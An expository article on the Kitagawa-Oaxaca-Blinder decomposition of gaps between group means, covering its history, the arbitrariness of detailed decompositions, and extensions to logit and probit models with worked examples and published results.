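# Explaining gaps between group means with non-linear models: the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition and functional decompositions

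## The gap in means and the linear decomposition, 1955–1973

The Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, or KOB decomposition, is a statistical method for explaining why the average of an outcome differs between two groups. It splits the difference into a part due to differences in the groups' characteristics and a part due to differences in how those characteristics relate to the outcome. Demographers apply it to birth and death rates, and economists apply it mostly to wages. It is named after the sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, who published a version for rates in 1955, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, who each published a version for regressions in 1973.

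*Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical case. A health department worker notices that fewer patients die at hospital K than at hospital H. K may receive patients who are easier to treat, or its staff may provide better care. The department wants to know which, so that it can decide how to allocate training and resources between the hospitals.

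Suppose, with invented figures, that the department knows only whether each patient's case is mild or severe. At H, half the cases are severe, and 2% of mild and 10% of severe patients die, which makes 6% overall. At K, only a quarter of the cases are severe, and the death rates are 2% and 8%, or 3.5% overall. The gap, K's mean minus H's, is −2.5 percentage points. If K's patients died at H's rates, K's overall death rate would be 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%. Nobody observes this rate, but it splits the gap in two. Going from 6% to 4% changes only the mix of patients, so the mix accounts for 2 of the 2.5 points. The remaining half point, from 4% to 3.5%, reflects the different death rates and comes from the care, or from anything else that differs between patients of equal severity.

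All later work in this field uses some version of that calculation, and its terms are standard. The measured characteristics are the covariates, X; here the only one is severity. The mean outcome for people with given covariates is the conditional expectation, E[Y | X = x], written f_H(x) for group H and f_K(x) for group K. The 4% is a counterfactual mean, which is one group's conditional expectation averaged over the other group's covariates. The 2 points are the explained part of the gap, and the half point is the unexplained part. H is the reference group, the group whose conditional expectation is used to convert the difference in covariates into a difference in mean outcomes.

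### The two-part identity

Write E_H and E_K for averages over the members of each group. A group's overall mean equals the average of its conditional expectation over its own covariates, so E_H[Y] = E_H[f_H(X)], and likewise for K. The counterfactual mean in the hospital example is E_K[f_H(X)]. Subtract it from the gap and add it back:

E_K[Y] − E_H[Y] = { E_K[f_K(X)] − E_K[f_H(X)] } + { E_K[f_H(X)] − E_H[f_H(X)] }

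The first pair of braces contains the unexplained part, because only the conditional expectation changes and the covariates remain K's. The second pair contains the explained part, because only the covariates change and the conditional expectation remains H's.

The derivation does not depend on the shape of f_H or f_K. They can be straight lines, tables of death rates or the output of a machine-learning model, and the two parts still add up to the gap. The identity requires only a value of f_H for every kind of patient that K treats. If K treats burn victims but H never admits them, we cannot estimate from H's records how they would fare at H. This problem does not arise when H also treats every kind of patient that K treats, a condition statisticians call overlap.

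The shape of the conditional expectation does affect how much one has to know about the covariates. If it is a straight line, the average prediction equals the prediction at the average, so a group's mean schooling is enough to predict its mean income. If it is a curve, mean schooling is generally not enough. Suppose income is schooling squared divided by four in both groups. If everyone in H has 12 years of schooling, mean income there is 36. If half of K has 10 years and half has 14, their incomes are 25 and 49, and the mean is 37. The groups have the same mean schooling and the same conditional expectation, so a calculation from mean schooling alone would find no gap. The actual gap of 1 is entirely explained, because it comes from the difference in the spread of schooling.

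The derivation also works with the other counterfactual mean, E_H[f_K(X)], which makes K the reference group:

E_K[Y] − E_H[Y] = { E_K[f_K(X)] − E_H[f_K(X)] } + { E_H[f_K(X)] − E_H[f_H(X)] }

This time the explained part comes first. H's patients would have a mortality of 5% at K's death rates, so the explained part of the hospital gap is now −1.5 points instead of −2, and the unexplained part is −1 instead of −0.5, though both splits are arithmetically correct.

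### Kitagawa's rates

Kitagawa started from standardization, an older demographic technique. Two populations with different age structures will have different death rates even if people of the same age die equally often in both. To compare them fairly, demographers applied each population's age-specific death rates to one standard population and measured the difference that remained. In "Components of a Difference between Two Rates", Kitagawa extended this method to split the whole difference into two components, one for composition and one for the specific rates. Li (2017) recounts in *Rate decomposition for aggregate data using Das Gupta's method* that the first application concerned job mobility in two cities, with migrant status and time spent in the labor force as the factors.

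Divide each group into cells, for instance age bands. Let p_Hc be the share of group H in cell c and r_Hc the rate of the outcome there, and similarly for K. In the notation used here, Kitagawa's formulas for a single factor are:

Explained = Σ ½(r_Hc + r_Kc) × (p_Kc − p_Hc)

Unexplained = Σ ½(p_Hc + p_Kc) × (r_Kc − r_Hc)

The sums run over the cells. Kitagawa labelled the two components "gross" and "residual". The reference is the simple average of the two groups' rates, and later authors have proposed other compromises.

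Li works through an example using figures from a 1988 study by Clogg and Eliason on the desire for more children. Group H is women with four or more children, and group K is women with one child. About 11.5% of H want more children, compared with 72.1% of K, a gap of 60.6 percentage points. But the women in K are also much younger.

| Age | H: share of group | H: want more | K: share of group | K: want more |
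|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 3.2% | 37.0% | 46.9% | 90.1% |
| 25–29 | 17.8% | 19.1% | 26.9% | 76.9% |
| 30–34 | 26.3% | 15.2% | 12.4% | 56.3% |
| 35–39 | 28.0% | 5.0% | 7.6% | 20.3% |
| 40–44 | 24.7% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 10.4% |

In the youngest band, the average of the two rates is 63.6% and K's share exceeds H's by 43.7 points, so this band adds 27.8 points to the explained part. The next band adds a little more, and the three oldest bands, where H has the larger shares, reduce the total to 23.1 points. The remaining 37.5 points are unexplained. They arise because women with one child are more likely to want another at any given age. Li reports the same split, 38% for age and 62% for the rates.

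Averaging the two sets of rates hides how much the choice of reference matters here. The age difference accounts for 13.7 points of the gap, less than a quarter, when valued at H's rates alone, but 32.5 points, more than half, when valued at K's. The results differ because, as the table shows, the share wanting more children falls steeply with age among women with one child, from 90% to 10%, so a younger population makes a large difference. Among women with four or more, the share starts at 37%, so it can fall by at most 37 points. In other data, changing the reference can even reverse the sign of a component.

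### The regression versions

Cells become impractical once there are many covariates, or continuous ones such as years of work experience. Regression gets around this by imposing a straight-line relationship. For each group separately, the analyst fits

f_H(x) = a_H + Σ b_Hj x_j and f_K(x) = a_K + Σ b_Kj x_j,

where j runs over the covariates, the b's are slopes and the a's are intercepts. Ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting such a line, makes the errors average out to zero in each group, so the fitted line passes exactly through the group's means. Write m_Hj and m_Kj for the two groups' means of covariate j. With H as the reference group, the identity becomes:

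Explained = Σ b_Hj × (m_Kj − m_Hj)

Unexplained = (a_K − a_H) + Σ (b_Kj − b_Hj) × m_Kj

An invented example with one covariate illustrates both versions. In group H, income is 10 + 2 × schooling, and mean schooling is 12 years. In group K, income is 4 + 3 × schooling, and mean schooling is 14 years. Mean income is therefore 34 in H and 46 in K, a gap of 12.

With H as reference, the counterfactual mean is the mean income K's members would have on H's line, 10 + 2 × 14 = 38. The explained part is 38 − 34 = 4, because K's members have two extra years of schooling, each worth 2 on H's line. The unexplained part is 46 − 38 = 8. With K as reference, the counterfactual mean is the mean income H's members would have on K's line, 4 + 3 × 12 = 40. Each extra year is worth 3 on K's line, so the explained part is 46 − 40 = 6, and the unexplained part is 40 − 34 = 6. Depending on the reference group,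 an analyst could report that schooling accounts for a third of the gap or for half of it.

The 2 units that move between the parts are the product of the difference in slopes (3 − 2) and the difference in schooling (14 − 12). They arise because K has both more schooling and a higher return to it, and they cannot be attributed to one or the other by arithmetic alone. Kitagawa also offered a three-component version that reports this product separately as an interaction. In the schooling example, it gives 4 for schooling, 6 for the different lines and 2 for the interaction. The averaged reference splits the interaction equally, giving 5 for schooling and 7 for the different lines.

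Oaxaca (1973), in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, used the regression version to estimate how much discrimination women faced in the United States. The reasoning came from Gary Becker's theory of discrimination. In a later chapter that builds on the 1973 method, Oaxaca writes the ratio of men's to women's wages as the ratio of their productivities multiplied by D + 1, where D measures discrimination. After taking logarithms, the wage gap is the sum of a productivity term and a discrimination term. If the covariates capture productivity, these terms correspond to the explained and unexplained parts.

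Blinder (1973), in *Wage Discrimination*, estimated two kinds of wage equation to compare white men with black men and with white women. A structural equation includes covariates such as education and occupation, which may themselves result from discrimination. A reduced-form equation leaves these out and keeps only covariates settled beforehand, such as family background. The two equations had very different implications for the wage gaps. Combining their results, Blinder attributed 70% of the race gap and 100% of the sex gap to "discrimination of various sorts".

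Oaxaca and Blinder did not know of Kitagawa's work. Blinder credited a 1968 study by Duncan with a technique "almost the same as mine", and Giesecke and Jann, in *Decomposition methods*, point to a 1971 paper by Winsborough and Dickenson as another forerunner.

### When the two approaches coincide

The joint name "Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder" is recent. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, found 717 references to a decomposition by that name on Google Scholar in September 2024, over 600 of them from after 2020. They conclude that the methods behind the name are the same under three conditions. The outcome must be binary, such as died or survived. Every covariate must be categorical, entered as a set of 0/1 indicators of which exactly one applies to each person. The regression must be a linear probability model, which is ordinary least squares applied to the 0/1 outcome.

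For one categorical covariate, the regression and cell decompositions can be shown to match by regressing each group's outcome on one indicator per category, with no intercept. Each indicator's coefficient is the outcome rate in that category, and its mean is the category's share of the group. The explained part of the regression decomposition is therefore a sum of rates times differences in shares. If the analyst averages the two groups' coefficients, the result is exactly Kitagawa's pair of components. If the analyst uses one group's coefficients instead, the result is a cell decomposition with that group's rates as the standard.

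Oaxaca and Sierminska conclude that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the regression method. Kitagawa probably would not have described it that way. An earlier version of their paper, *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2023), quotes a 1955 passage in which Kitagawa denies that a difference between two rates is like the total variance in a regression, of which each added variable explains more.

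Their conclusion is right about the kinds of data each method can be used with, but two details complicate it. First, the proof does not depend on the outcome being binary, since a regression on category indicators returns category means for incomes as well as for deaths. The binary condition reflects Kitagawa's interest in rates. Second, when there are several covariates, such as age and sex, the regression reproduces the rate in every cell only if it has an indicator for every combination of age and sex. Separate indicators for age and for sex force the effect of age to be the same for men and women, which may not hold in the actual rates.

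Kitagawa's table of rates is more flexible than Oaxaca and Blinder's linear regressions in the shapes of relationship it can represent. Its rates can rise, fall and rise again with age, and can do so differently for each sex. Oaxaca and Blinder's 1973 method can handle many covariates, including continuous ones, but it assumes that the outcome is linear in them. Later attempts to bring non-linear models into the decomposition try to regain the flexibility while keeping the covariates.

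### What the unexplained part means

Oaxaca and Blinder both interpreted the unexplained part as discrimination, but the identity alone does not support this interpretation. In *Women, Work, and Wages*, a 1981 report on unequal pay, the National Research Council wrote that this interpretation requires two "very strong assumptions": that the analyst has measured every relevant factor, and has measured each one without error. The Council thought these assumptions are virtually never completely satisfied in practice.

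In most of the wage studies the Council reviewed, workers' characteristics accounted for very little of the earnings gap between men and women. Only two studies explained more than a fifth of it, and neither explained half. The Council attributed their relative success largely to a more complete measure of actual work experience. Better data on one covariate had reduced the unexplained part of the gap without any change in how employers treated workers. Adding an omitted covariate has this effect only if the covariate is related to both sex and earnings and captures something the included covariates do not.

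The explained part is just as hard to interpret. Oaxaca (2007), in *The challenge of measuring labor market discrimination against women*, asked whether people can agree on which qualifications are relevant, and how anyone could know that women's different career choices don't result from past discrimination. If they do, a decomposition that includes occupation as a covariate will count some discrimination as explained. Blinder's two equations were an early attempt to deal with this problem.

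Without further assumptions, the split is descriptive. Opacic, in *Disparity Analysis*, treats the KOB decomposition as the model example of a descriptive approach to group disparities and contrasts it with a prescriptive approach, which concerns how a disparity would change if someone intervened on a factor that people can manipulate. The health department's question is partly prescriptive. The half point it could not explain might reflect better care at K, or severe cases that are a little less severe at K than at H in ways the records do not show. To attribute the half point to care, the department would have to assume that patients with the same recorded severity do not differ between the hospitals in anything else that affects their survival.

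## Why the unexplained part cannot be divided uniquely among covariates

Analysts usually want more than the total explained and unexplained parts of a gap. If men and women with the same recorded characteristics earn different amounts, for example, an analyst will want to know whether women get a smaller return on schooling, on experience or on something else. A detailed decomposition is meant to show this by giving each covariate a share of both parts. In a linear model, the choice of reference group fixes each covariate's share of the explained part. Its share of the unexplained part also depends on where the analyst places the covariate's zero, which cannot be determined from the data.

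### One term for each covariate

The previous section's regression formulas, which took H as the reference group, are already sums over covariates, so the detailed decomposition simply reads off the terms. With K as the reference group, covariate j, with slopes b and group means m, contributes:

Explained: b_Kj × (m_Kj − m_Hj)

Unexplained: (b_Kj − b_Hj) × m_Hj

The intercepts contribute a_K − a_H, all of it to the unexplained part.

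Koh (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups*, writes the linear decomposition in a general version of this form and notes that each term is zero when the difference behind it is zero. If both groups have the same slope on schooling, schooling contributes nothing to the unexplained part. This property can lead readers to interpret the terms as causes, for example by taking schooling's unexplained term to be the part of a wage gap that arises because employers reward men's and women's schooling differently.

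### Moving the zero point

In the schooling example, income is 10 + 2 × schooling in group H and 4 + 3 × schooling in group K, and the mean member of H has 12 years of schooling. With K as reference, the unexplained part is 6. The intercepts contribute 4 − 10 = −6 and schooling contributes (3 − 2) × 12 = +12. An analyst would report that K's higher return to schooling accounts for twice the unexplained part, and that something else offsets half of that contribution.

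Now suppose the analyst records schooling as years beyond the twelfth. Nobody's schooling or income has changed. The same two lines are now 34 + 2 × (extra years) and 40 + 3 × (extra years), and the mean member of H has 0 extra years. The intercepts contribute 40 − 34 = +6 and schooling contributes 1 × 0 = 0. Other zero points give other answers:

| Schooling counted from | Intercepts | Schooling | Unexplained part |
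|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | −6 | +12 | 6 |
| 6 years | 0 | +6 | 6 |
| 12 years | +6 | 0 | 6 |
| 20 years | +14 | −8 | 6 |

The unexplained total is the vertical distance between the two lines at 12 years of schooling, so it does not depend on where the schooling scale has its zero point. The detailed decomposition assigns the intercepts the distance between the lines at the zero point, and assigns schooling the change in that distance between the zero point and 12 years. Since the lines are not parallel, moving the zero point changes how much is assigned to each.

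Subtracting a constant c from everyone's value of a covariate leaves the slopes unchanged and raises each group's intercept by c times its slope. This moves c × (b_Kj − b_Hj) from the covariate's unexplained contribution to that of the intercepts. The covariate's explained contribution stays the same because both groups' means fall by c, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. Changing the covariate's unit affects neither contribution. For example, measuring schooling in months instead of years multiplies the means by twelve and divides the slopes by twelve, so their products stay the same.

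If education is measured from zero years of schooling, the intercepts describe people with no schooling, and often the data include no such people, which weakens the case for treating zero as the natural origin. Giesecke and Jann (2024), in *Decomposition Methods in the Social Sciences*, use a 2015 German survey in which years of education range from 7 to 18. The gap in mean log wages between men (K, the reference group) and women (H) is 0.205, of which 0.115 is unexplained. Education, measured from zero years, contributes 0.052 to the unexplained part, or nearly half. When Giesecke and Jann measure education from its average of 12.8 years instead, its contribution falls to 0.0005 and the intercepts' contribution rises from 0.026 to 0.077. Education's explained contribution is −0.019 in both cases.

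More data would not remove the ambiguity in that survey, even though neither of education's two unexplained contributions is statistically distinguishable from zero. The invented example has no sampling error, and the contribution of schooling there is still 12, 0 or −8.

### Omitted categories

Categorical covariates have the same problem, even though they have no zero point to shift. A regression cannot estimate an intercept and a separate coefficient for every category, because each person belongs to exactly one category, so the indicators always add up to 1. The usual solution is to leave one category out. The intercept then represents the omitted category, and every other coefficient measures a difference from it.

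The hospitals from the previous section have one such covariate, severity. Mild patients die at a rate of 2% in both hospitals, while severe patients die at 10% in H and 8% in K. With H as reference, the unexplained part is −0.5 percentage points. If the analyst omits the mild category, the intercepts are both 2%, so they contribute nothing and severity contributes the whole −0.5. If the analyst omits the severe category, the intercepts are 10% and 8% and contribute −2. Severity then contributes +1.5, because being a mild case lowers the death rate by 8 points at H and only 6 at K, and three quarters of K's patients are mild. From the same four death rates, the first analyst would conclude that the treatment of severe cases accounts for K's entire advantage, while the second would conclude that K has a 2-point advantage for all patients but loses most of it on mild ones.

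The explained part for severity as a whole is again unchanged, at −2 either way. With more than two categories, each category's contribution to the explained part also depends on which category is omitted, and only the sum of the contributions stays fixed.

Economists took some time to accept that this division is not unique. In a footnote to his 1973 article, Blinder argued from a case with only two categories that the choice of omitted category did not matter. F. L. Jones replied in 1983 that it did, and called the detailed values "inherently arbitrary" (quoted in Yun, 2003, *A Simple Solution to the Identification Problem in Detailed Wage Decompositions*). The general result came from *Identification in Detailed Wage Decompositions* (Oaxaca and Ransom, 1999), which showed that a set of category indicators makes a fixed contribution to the explained part but not to the unexplained part,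 and that continuous covariates have a similar problem.

The choice of omitted category can greatly change the contributions to the unexplained part. *The Econometrics of Wage Decompositions*, a set of lecture notes by Oaxaca (2009), decomposes the salary gap between male and female professors in the United States. With men as K, women as H and K as the reference, the gap is 26.6 log points (hundredths of a natural logarithm, very roughly percent), of which 9.0 are unexplained. If professors without an advanced degree are the omitted category, degree type contributes −19.3 points to the unexplained part and the intercepts contribute 21.9. If professors with a Ph.D. are the omitted category, the contributions are −1.1 and 3.7.

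Both pairs add up to 2.6, so one could report the intercepts and degree type together. Oaxaca notes that this gives a fixed answer when there is only one categorical covariate, provided one assumes that there would be no intercept without it. With two, such as occupation and region, there is no more reason to combine the intercepts with one than with the other. Yun points out that adding the intercepts to both would count them twice.

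Changing the omitted category can change the sign of a contribution as well as its size. Suppose men earn more than women at two levels of education, but their advantage is smaller at the higher level. If the lower level is omitted, the higher level's contribution appears as discrimination against men. Gardeazabal and Ugidos (2002) found this in a 1995 survey of 164,270 Spanish workers. Five-year college graduates contributed −0.6 percentage points to measured discrimination against women when three-year graduates were the omitted category, and a positive amount when any other level was omitted.

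### The normalization

If every choice of omitted category gives a different answer, one could try them all and take the average. Yun proposed this, and showed that a single regression per group is enough to do it. The steps, for each group separately, are:

1. Estimate the regression with any category omitted, and give that category a coefficient of 0.
2. Take the simple average of all the coefficients, including the 0.
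3. Subtract this average from every coefficient and add it to the intercept.

The new coefficients sum to zero, and each measures a departure from the average category. They are the same whichever category the analyst originally omitted. Gardeazabal and Ugidos (2004), in *More on Identification in Detailed Wage Decompositions*, reached the same solution by imposing the sum-to-zero condition during estimation. The journal version of Yun's proposal (2005) has the same title as the working paper.

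At hospital H, with mild omitted, the intercept is 2 and the coefficients are 0 and 8. Their average is 4, so the normalized intercept is 6 and the coefficients are −4 and +4. At K the intercept becomes 5 and the coefficients −3 and +3. In percentage points, the decompositions of the unexplained part are:

| Coding | Intercepts | Mild | Severe | Severity as a whole | Unexplained part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
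| Mild omitted | 0 | omitted | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Severe omitted | −2 | +1.5 | omitted | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Normalized | −1 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Gardeazabal and Ugidos point out that normalizing lets researchers compare detailed results across studies that omit different categories, at least if the studies use the same set of categories. Yun later extended the method to non-linear models such as logit and probit. Giesecke and Jann note that these models have the same zero-point and omitted-category problems as linear ones.

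### A convention in place of a choice

Gardeazabal and Ugidos describe the normalized figures as estimates of the "true" contribution of each category. The quotation marks are warranted because, in the hospital table, mild patients die at the same rate in both hospitals, yet the normalized decomposition gives them a contribution of +0.75. It compares them with an average category in which K does 1 point better, so equal death rates count against K.

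A formula makes clear what the normalization does. Let d_c be K's rate minus H's in category c, and p_Kc the share of K's members in that category. With H as reference and severity as the only covariate, every coding discussed so far amounts to choosing weights w_c that add up to 1:

Intercepts = Σ w_c × d_c

Covariate = Σ (p_Kc − w_c) × d_c

Omitting a category gives it a weight of 1 and the others 0. Normalizing gives every category the same weight. If d_c is the same in every category, the covariate contributes zero under any weights. Otherwise its contribution depends on the weights, and there is no special reason to choose equal ones, which describe an imaginary population with equal numbers in each category.

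With equal weights, the contributions also depend on how finely the categories are drawn. Suppose severe cases are divided into two types with identical death rates. Severe cases now receive two thirds of the weight instead of half. The intercepts' contribution goes from −1 to −1.33 and severity's goes from +0.5 to +0.83, even though no patient's outcome has changed.

For this reason Giesecke and Jann consider a weighted normalization "probably superior". It weights each category by its share of the population, so small categories have little influence and splitting or merging similar ones changes little. In their German data, with education in four categories, the unexplained contribution of education is 0.092 if the lowest category is omitted and 0.031 if the medium vocational one is. Normalizing with a simple average gives −0.026. Much of the difference comes from the "medium general"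 category, which contains about 7% of the people in the survey and has the largest unexplained advantage for men. The simple average gives it as much weight as the vocational category, which contains 56%.

Yun had already considered and rejected weighting. If the weights are each group's own shares, the covariate contributes nothing to either group's mean, so its explained and unexplained contributions must cancel exactly. Severity would contribute −2 to the explained part of the hospital gap and +2 to the unexplained part, whatever the quality of care. Using the same weights for both groups avoids this exact cancellation, but if the groups have a similar mix of categories, it pushes every covariate's unexplained contribution toward zero, just as measuring education from its average did. The two versions have different faults, and the data cannot determine which is worse.

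The normalization also cannot help with continuous covariates, as Yun concedes in a footnote, because they have infinitely many possible zero points and the analyst cannot average over them as over a finite list. Analysts have to follow the customs of their field to choose a zero point. The same education data can therefore have a normalized contribution when the analyst enters them as categories but not when they are entered as years.

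*A new outlook on identification in detailed wage decompositions* goes further and argues that the problem never existed and that researchers had misread the coefficients of category indicators. On that view, the normalization has "important drawbacks". Giesecke and Jann, more mildly, find some arbitrariness in every normalization and pass on advice from Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo to choose the omitted category for a substantive reason and keep the results as they are. Some researchers have stopped dividing the unexplained part. Koh's method, published in 2026, for example, divides only the explained part among covariates.

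Another option is to report the differences d_c themselves, which are 0 for mild patients and −2 for severe ones and need no zero point. The health department would learn more from those two numbers than from any row of the table. With twenty covariates, however, the difference between the groups is a function of twenty variables, which is too complicated to print. Breaking it into a piece for each covariate, as functional decompositions do, again requires choosing where each piece is zero.

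## Decomposition formulas for binary and other non-linear outcomes

Suppose that in both groups the outcome is the square of a single covariate, Y = X². X can be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and positive and negative values are equally common. In group H, the absolute value of X is 2 for a quarter of the members and 1 for the rest, so the mean outcome is ¼ × 4 + ¾ × 1 = 1.75. In group K the shares are reversed, so the mean is 3.25 and the gap is 1.5. Since f_H and f_K are the same function, the unexplained part is zero and the whole gap comes from the covariate.

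Linear regression gives the opposite answer and puts the entire gap of 1.5 in the unexplained part. In each group the outcome is as high at X = −2 as at X = 2, so the best-fitting line is flat, with an intercept of 1.75 in H and 3.25 in K. The unexplained part is the difference between these intercepts, and the explained part is zero because the mean of X is zero in both groups. In a wage study, an analyst might interpret the unexplained part as discrimination, although the same rule sets everyone's outcome.

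The analyst could correct the regression by entering X² as the covariate instead of X. The group means of X² are 1.75 and 3.25 and its slope is 1 in both groups, so the explained part becomes 1.5, the correct value. The linear method can therefore handle a curved relationship if the analyst knows its form. If the regression contains several powers of the same covariate, Giesecke and Jann advise reporting only the sum of their contributions, since the separate terms mean little.

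### Predicting first and averaging afterwards

A sloping straight line eventually predicts probabilities below 0 or above 1, so binary outcomes are usually modelled with logit or probit instead. Both models start with a score that is linear in the covariates, s = a + Σ b_j x_j, and convert it into a probability with an S-shaped curve F. The logit curve is F(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and the probit curve is the cumulative normal distribution. On the logit curve, scores of 0, 2 and 4 correspond to probabilities of 50%, 88.1% and 98.2%. Raising the score from 0 to 2 therefore adds 38.1 percentage points, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds only 10.1.

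Because of this bend, group means of the covariates are not enough to calculate the groups' outcome rates, just as mean schooling was not enough when income depended on schooling squared. Suppose the same logit curve applies to both groups, everyone in H has a score of 2, and half of K has a score of 0 and half a score of 4. The average score is 2 in both groups, but the outcome rate is 88.1% in H and (50% + 98.2%) / 2 = 74.1% in K. The wider spread of scores in K explains the entire gap of −14 points.

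The solution is to predict the outcome for each person and average afterwards. With K as the reference group, the analyst:

1. fits the model to K's members, which gives f_K;
2. uses f_K to predict the outcome of each member of H from that person's covariates;
3. averages these predictions to get the counterfactual mean, E_H[f_K(X)].

The two parts of the gap then follow as in the linear case. Fairlie (2006), in *An Extension of the Blinder-Oaxaca Decomposition Technique to Logit and Probit Models*, points out that the average prediction of a logit model with an intercept exactly equals the observed rate of the group it was fitted to, so the two parts add up to the observed gap. A probit model's average prediction differs very slightly from the observed rate. Even when the parts add up exactly, the counterfactual mean can be wrong if the true relationship does not follow the fitted curve.

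### Switching covariates pair by pair

Dividing the explained part among covariates is harder than computing it. In a linear model, a year of schooling adds the same amount to everyone's predicted outcome. In a logit model, it adds more to a predicted probability near 50% than to one near 98%, so its effect depends on all the other covariates. Fairlie developed a method for handling this in a 1999 study of the gap in self-employment between black and white Americans.

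The method changes members of K into members of H one covariate at a time and records how the average prediction changes. Suppose that there are two covariates and that the groups are the same size, so that each member of K has a partner in H. Write x_1K and x_1H for the partners' values of the first covariate, and likewise for the second. The contributions are the averages over all pairs of:

First covariate: F(a + b_1 x_1K + b_2 x_2K) − F(a + b_1 x_1H + b_2 x_2K)

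Second covariate: F(a + b_1 x_1H + b_2 x_2K) − F(a + b_1 x_1H + b_2 x_2H)

The middle prediction is for a composite person who has the first covariate of one partner and the second covariate of the other. It appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so adding the contributions cancels it and leaves the explained part.

As an invented example, suppose the outcome is owning a home computer. Someone with neither a college degree nor a high income has a score of 0, and each of these adds 2. In one pair, the member of K has both and the member of H has neither, so their predicted probabilities are 98.2% and 50%. Taking away the degree lowers the first probability to 88.1%, so the degree contributes 10.1 percentage points. Taking away the high income as well lowers it to 50%, so income contributes 38.1 points. The total is 48.2 points in either order, but if income were switched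 first, it would contribute 10.1 points and the degree 38.1.

Real groups differ in size and their members do not come in pairs. Fairlie therefore proceeds as follows:

1. Fit the model to one of the groups or to a pooled sample. A pooled model includes an indicator for group membership, which plays no part in the later steps.
2. Predict everyone's probability.
3. Draw a random subsample of the larger group that is as big as the smaller group.
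4. Rank the people in each by predicted probability, and pair those with the same rank.
5. Switch the covariates one after another, averaging the change in probability at each step. All the indicators for a categorical covariate, such as region, switch together.
6. Repeat with new subsamples, 1,000 of them in Fairlie's application, and average the results.

Apart from variation due to random subsampling, the contributions add up exactly to the explained part. Their individual sizes depend on two conventions, the order of switching covariates and the method of pairing people across the groups. The pairing determines whose characteristics the calculation combines into composite people. Pairing by rank matches the people most likely to own a computer in one group with those most likely to own one in the other. Random pairing gave Fairlie fairly similar results, and Fairlie later made it part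 of the method, along with a random order of covariates. The method does not divide the unexplained part, which Fairlie left aside because its components are so hard to interpret.

### A logit and a linear decomposition of the same gap

Fairlie's main application uses a United States survey from August 2000. Among adults aged 25 to 55, 72.9% of white respondents (K) and 42.6% of black respondents (H) had a computer at home, a gap of 30.3 percentage points. The table compares contributions to the explained part under the logit method and under a linear probability model. Both models are estimated from a pooled sample of all races.

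| Covariates | Logit (points) | Linear (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 7.99 | 8.23 |
| Education | 3.69 | 3.86 |
| Marital status and children | 2.89 | 2.25 |
| Region | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Central-city residence | −0.19 | −0.16 |
| Sex and age | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Explained part | 15.19 | 14.88 |

Both models explain half of the gap, and income accounts for about half of the explained part. Probit gives an explained part of 15.12 points. The models agree because both groups' ownership rates lie near the middle of the range, where the S-shaped curve is almost straight. The choice of reference group made far more difference here than the curve did. The logit method gives an explained part of 15.1 points with the coefficients of white respondents and 18.6 points with those of black respondents.

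The second comparison, from the 1999 self-employment study, gave a very different result for the gap between black and white business owners in the rate of leaving self-employment. With black owners as the reference group, the logit method attributes 1.8 percentage points of the gap (11.1%) to differences in assets, while a linear probability model attributes 18.1 points (114.4%). White owners' assets were about seven times as large on average. The linear model's predicted exit rate keeps changing as assets grow, even though the risk of leaving cannot fall much further once it is already low. The model included a squared term for assets, but this did not add enough curvature to correct the problem.

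These two cases suggest that a linear model works well if the outcome is neither rare nor nearly universal and the groups' covariates are not too far apart. Fairlie (2017), in *Addressing Path Dependence and Incorporating Sample Weights in the Nonlinear Blinder-Oaxaca Decomposition*, warns that linear results can be misleading, especially when the groups differ greatly on an influential covariate, as they did on assets.

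### Shares from a linear approximation

*Decomposition Analysis for a Binary Choice Model* (Yun, 2000) derives a decomposition for probit that requires neither pairs nor an order and also divides the unexplained part among the covariates. It uses two approximations. The first replaces each group's average prediction with the prediction at its average score. The second replaces the curve between the two average scores with a straight line that has the curve's slope at one of them. The gap then equals the sum of one term per covariate for each part, plus two remainders for the approximation errors. Rescaling the terms makes them add up to the exact explained and unexplained parts.

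In *Decomposing Differences in the First Moment*, which appeared in *Economics Letters* in 2004, Yun (2003) extended the approach to non-linear functions in general. With K as the reference group, covariate j receives these shares:

Share of explained part = b_Kj × (m_Kj − m_Hj) / Σ b_Kl × (m_Kl − m_Hl)

Share of unexplained part = (b_Kj − b_Hj) × m_Hj / Σ (b_Kl − b_Hl) × m_Hl

The sums run over all covariates l, and in the second formula the intercept counts as a covariate that equals 1 for everyone. The numerators are the terms of the linear detailed decomposition, applied to the score instead of the outcome. The slope of the curve cancels because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. In effect, the analyst applies an ordinary KOB decomposition to the score and divides the gap in probabilities in the same proportions. In the computer example, the degree and the high income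 each add 2 to the score, so the method assigns 24.1 of the 48.2 points to each.

The two totals are exact, or nearly so for probit, because they come from individual predictions. Only the division among covariates is approximate. Giesecke and Jann expect the approximation to be poor if many people have scores where F is strongly curved, or if the groups' means or coefficients are far apart. The formula for the explained shares can also give no answer. When everyone in H had a score of 2 and K's scores were 0 and 4, the average scores were equal, so the formula divides zero by zero and cannot split the −14 points among the covariates. If the average scores are nearly equal, the shares can be very large. For example, if one covariate raises K's average score by 1 and another lowers it by 0.9, their shares are 10 and −9.

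Yun applied the 2000 version to women's participation in the labor market, using a United States survey from March 1995. The participation rate was 81.9% among white women and 75.3% among women of other races, and almost all of this gap was unexplained.

Giesecke and Jann ran all three methods on the 2015 German survey from the previous section. The outcome is whether a person supervises others at work, which 36.8% of men (K) and 22.1% of women (H) do. Men are the reference group, and the figures are in percentage points.

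| | Pairwise switching, random order | Shares from linear approximation | Linear probability model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explained part** | 4.95 | 4.95 | 5.04 |
| Education | −0.51 | −0.57 | −0.65 |
| Full-time experience | 1.85 | 1.70 | 1.89 |
| Part-time experience | 3.60 | 3.82 | 3.80 |
| **Unexplained part** | 9.73 | 9.73 | 9.64 |
| Education | not divided | 3.20 | 12.69 |
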